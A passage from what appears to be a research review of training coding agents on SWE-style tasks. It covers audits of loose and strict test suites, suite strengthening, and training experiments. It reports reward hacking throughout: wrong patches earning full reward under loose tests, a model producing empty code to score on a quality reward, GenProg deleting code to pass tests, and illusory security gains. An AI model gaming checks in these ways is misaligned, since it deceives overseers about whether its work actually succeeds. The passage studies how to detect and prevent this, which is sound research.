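- A correct patch solved the issue in a different way from the reference. If it earned nothing, the tests were too strict.

| Verdict | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Usable as it stands | 6,267 | 35.1% |
| Usable once the agent adds a missing requirement to the issue | 1,233 | 6.9% |
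| Tests too loose | 5,351 | 30.0% |
| Tests too strict | 3,143 | 17.6% |
| Tests check something other than the issue | 885 | 5.0% |
| Reference patch does not fully fix the issue | 926 | 5.2% |
| No usable verdict | 56 | 0.3% |

One of the loosest suites was for an issue in which the image library Pillow crashed when inverting a black-and-white image. The only test that decided the reward called the function without checking the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged earned full reward.

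The 1,233 rewritten issues had the opposite problem, because their tests required behavior that the issues didn't mention. A user of Cookiecutter, which creates new projects from templates, complained that it deleted existing files when a hook script failed. Two of the three deciding tests also required it to keep the files when a template used an undefined variable. An agent that fixed only what the user reported received no reward, so the auditing agent extended the issue to cover both failures. It was not allowed to extend an issue when the tests required an internal detail of the reference patch, because the issue would then have asked for a copy of one particular fix.

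Aligning the issue with the tests does not make the tests thorough. In Scale-SWE, a language model wrote each issue from the tests. Only 11.8% of its usable tasks needed a rewritten issue, the lowest share of the three collections, but it also had the highest share of loose test suites, at 35.5%.

Running the patches confirms that they earned the reward, but the claim that a patch is wrong rests on one model's judgement, and some of its verdicts are debatable. For example, after Python 3.11 renamed the class `EnumMeta` to `EnumType`, an issue called for the same change in the hardware-design library Amaranth. The agent's "wrong" patch made `EnumType` a second name for the existing class, and it passed all 20 deciding tests. The agent considered the patch wrong because it didn't rename anything. But Python itself kept both names for the class, so a maintainer might well have accepted the patch.

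### Repairing the loose suites

To avoid discarding 5,351 tasks whose only known fault was in the tests, Liu and colleagues had the same model rewrite those tests, and they let it see the reference patch. Every new check had to follow from the issue or from the project's established public behaviour. They told the model not to test private helper functions, internal constants or the exact wording of the reference patch, because such checks would have made the suites too strict.

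The model strengthened 4,909 suites, classified 281 as not weak after all, and failed on the rest. It added about four tests per suite on average and sometimes corrected an existing one. One original test contained the line `assertTrue(len(acls), 1)`, which appears to require a list of length one. But `assertTrue` treats its second argument as an error message, so any non-empty list passed. The new version compares the list with its exact expected contents.

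Liu and colleagues accepted a strengthened suite if the reference patch still passed and the old code still failed. The original suites had already passed this check, so it does not show that the new tests reject the wrong patch that exposed the weakness. They later added a step that runs such a patch against both the original and strengthened suites, but only after they had produced the suites for training, and they have tried it on only 20 tasks. The step worked on doccmd, a tool that runs commands on code examples in documentation. The issue asked for doccmd to accept whole directories. A patch that looked only for files ending in `.md` or `.rst`, regardless of what the user had configured, passed the original tests but failed three of the new ones.

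Rajan's attempts at the same kind of repair suggest that the missing step matters. When a model wrote tests to block known wrong patches, 65 of 105 tests (61.9%) failed on the reference patch, which the Arctic-SWE check would catch. Rajan also had a model judge whether each new test would block its target, then ran the tests to find out. The runs could settle 61 of the verdicts that a test would block its target, and only 31 of those were right. In 16 cases the test passed on both the reference patch and the wrong one, which the Arctic-SWE check would miss.

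Some strengthened suites may also reject correct patches, because none of the checks that Liu and colleagues list ran them on a correct patch other than the reference. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a benchmark for tests that agents write, measures separately whether tests accept correct patches and whether they reject wrong ones. It warns that tests which reject wrong patches may still be unreliable. When Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) strengthen a benchmark in *Probe to Generate*, they add a safeguard by rewriting the reference patch without changing its behaviour and discarding any new test that the rewritten patch fails.

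### The same tasks with two sets of tests

Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, twice on the same 4,889 tasks, once with the original tests and once with the strengthened ones. They evaluated both runs at intervals on 483 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with four attempts at each task.

The model trained on strengthened tests scored higher at every comparison. It scored 59.1% at step 200, while the other model's best score through step 350 was 55.5%. Yet it appeared to have learned less from its training tasks. By step 250 it had mastered 29.0% of them, compared with 40.9% for the other model.

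A task counted as mastered once all eight attempts in a group passed, and training then dropped it for good. Loose tests make this much easier. Suppose a model's attempts at a task are right 70% of the time, wrong but good enough for the loose tests 20% of the time, and visibly wrong otherwise. The chance that all eight pass is

$$0.9^8 \approx 43\% \text{ with the loose tests}, \qquad 0.7^8 \approx 6\% \text{ with tests that catch every mistake.}$$

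With the loose tests, training will soon drop a task on which the model is still wrong 30% of the time.

Loose tests also remove the signal that would correct the mistakes, since the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt passes. Suppose six of the eight attempts are right and two are wrong but pass the loose tests. With tests that catch the two mistakes, the right attempts get a push of +0.25, the wrong ones get −0.75, and the task stays in use. (Arctic-SWE subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation.)

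This plausibly explains why lower mastery went with a better score, but the experiment does not isolate it. Liu and colleagues at one point treat the gap in mastery as an estimate of how much of the first model's success was false. They are more careful in their appendix, where they note that the two models wrote different patches. Strengthened tests that wrongly reject good patches would also lower mastery.

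Low mastery is not in itself a good sign. In another experiment, the researchers trained one model on the 7,500 tasks that the audit had found usable and another on 7,500 tasks that were nearly all rejected. The model trained on usable tasks did better on SWE-bench Verified and had also mastered more of its training tasks by step 250 (35.3% against 23.8%). Many of the rejected tasks had tests that were too strict, which makes a task hard to master for a different reason.

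### How far one pair of runs can be trusted

Each set of tests had only one training run. Liu and colleagues treat differences of less than about two points as ordinary variation between runs, though their scores are averaged over several checkpoints. A lead of at least 3.6 points at step 200, with the same direction at every other comparison, is probably more than chance. But successive scores from one run are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

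The auditing agent had also judged all 4,889 original suites too loose. Strengthening the tests would presumably help less in an ordinary collection, where about 30% of tasks have tests that are too loose. A later run with a 9-billion-parameter model added the strengthened tasks to the 7,500 usable ones and reached 65.7%, compared with 63.8% for an earlier run without them. Other training settings also changed between the runs, so the strengthened tests may not have contributed to the gain.

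The test suites used to measure the outcome have the faults described earlier. Li and colleagues altered the reference patches of SWE-bench Verified and found, for 77% of the tasks, at least one altered version that still passed the original tests. If training on stronger tests leads a model to write a correct patch where it would otherwise have written a wrong one that passed, its score stays the same, because both count as successes. The measured gain must therefore come from tasks whose tests the model would otherwise have failed, and it doesn't include any reduction in undetected mistakes.

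### Repeated runs on a smaller collection

A second experiment found no clear benefit from tests that catch more wrong patches. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on several versions of SWE-Gym, another public collection, with three runs for each version.

The researchers first looked for tests that reject correct patches. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each assertion, and if either judged it too strict, each wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue. A task counted as faulty if its tests rejected such a fix and the model that wrote it still judged the fix reasonable. Where the two models disagreed, they reviewed each other's fixes and debated. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% were faulty. The researchers repaired some by adding the missing requirement to the issue and removed the others.

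To catch wrong patches, they looked for inputs on which the old code and the reference patch agreed but a passing patch did not. Such a difference shows that the passing patch broke something. By this strict standard, 26.1% of the distinct passing patches were wrong, far more than Rajan found in recorded attempts, though the two samples came from different models and tasks and errors were confirmed differently. The researchers turned these inputs into 493 new tests for 143 tasks. They kept a test only if it accepted the reference patch and every other passing patch that they had not found to be wrong. Arctic-SWE lacked this protection against false rejections.

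Each training set had 512 tasks. The first column gives scores on 397 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the second gives scores on version 2 of SWE-bench Pro.

| Training tasks | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model before training) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original tasks, with never-solved ones replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |
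| Audited tasks with the new tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Auditing for false rejections raised scores on the two benchmarks by 2.4 and 2.7 points. Averaged over both benchmarks, every run on audited tasks improved more than any run on the original ones. Replacing only the tasks that the model never solved, a common shortcut, did not help on average. The harmful tasks were those that the model sometimes solved. Although 74% of the never-solved tasks had faulty tests, they did little harm because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail.

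In one of these, the task was to make the data library pandas warn users about a feature that was going to be dropped. The issue included no suggested wording, but a test required the developers' exact sentence. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. The two that reproduced the sentence passed, and four others failed only because their wording differed, so training pushed the model towards guessing or remembering the developers' words.

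The new tests against wrong patches made no detectable difference to scores, which changed by −0.1 points on Verified and +1.1 on Pro. During training, the reward on the 143 affected tasks was about 13 points lower than with the old tests, a drop similar to the lower mastery in Arctic-SWE. Zhang and colleagues then ran the new tests on patches from the model that had trained without them, which Liu and colleagues had not done, and its reward fell by about as much. In the two runs where they could make this comparison, the model trained on the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often. Nearly all of the drop therefore came from stricter scoring, and the model's behaviour had hardly changed.

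The two experiments may be compatible. Zhang and colleagues changed the tests for 28% of the tasks, and the new tests caught only about a quarter of the wrong patches in a sample. Liu and colleagues changed the tests for every task, trained for over four times as many steps, and dropped tasks after eight passes, which makes a false pass more harmful. The smaller experiment could also have missed a real gain. If we treat the runs as independent, their spread implies a standard error of about 1.4 points on the average difference, so a two-point benefit would have been hard to detect.

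For now, the evidence for removing false rejections is somewhat stronger, because it comes from repeated runs. The contest-problem experiments also support removing them, since most of the gain from the RobustTests suites disappeared without the filter for invalid tests.

### Rewards for security and maintainability

Neither experiment measured whether the trained models wrote more secure or more maintainable code. Stronger tests of behaviour might improve security a little, for instance by covering unusual inputs, but they don't reward clearer code.

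Models can also exploit a direct reward for quality. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, describes an experiment in which a model rewarded for quality alone produced empty code or comments because these scored well. GenProg had similarly passed weak tests by deleting code. The review found no well-documented study that used a model of maintainability as the training reward and then measured the result with independent tools.

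*Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) still requires patches to pass the tests first, which rules out empty code wherever the tests can detect it. A grading agent then inspects the passing patches in each group, runs further checks if needed, and ranks the patches by quality. Training moves some of the credit from the worse patches to the better ones. The method depends on the grader's judgment, and agents were poor substitutes for a human reviewer in earlier experiments.

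Security rewards can mislead in the same way as test results. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reports that a model can appear to improve on the security signal it trains against without a matching improvement on separate tests of whether its code works and is secure. In the paper's approach, an attacking agent writes working exploits against the code, so each reported hole comes with an input that demonstrates it. This prevents false alarms, but the model still isn't penalized for holes the attacker doesn't find.
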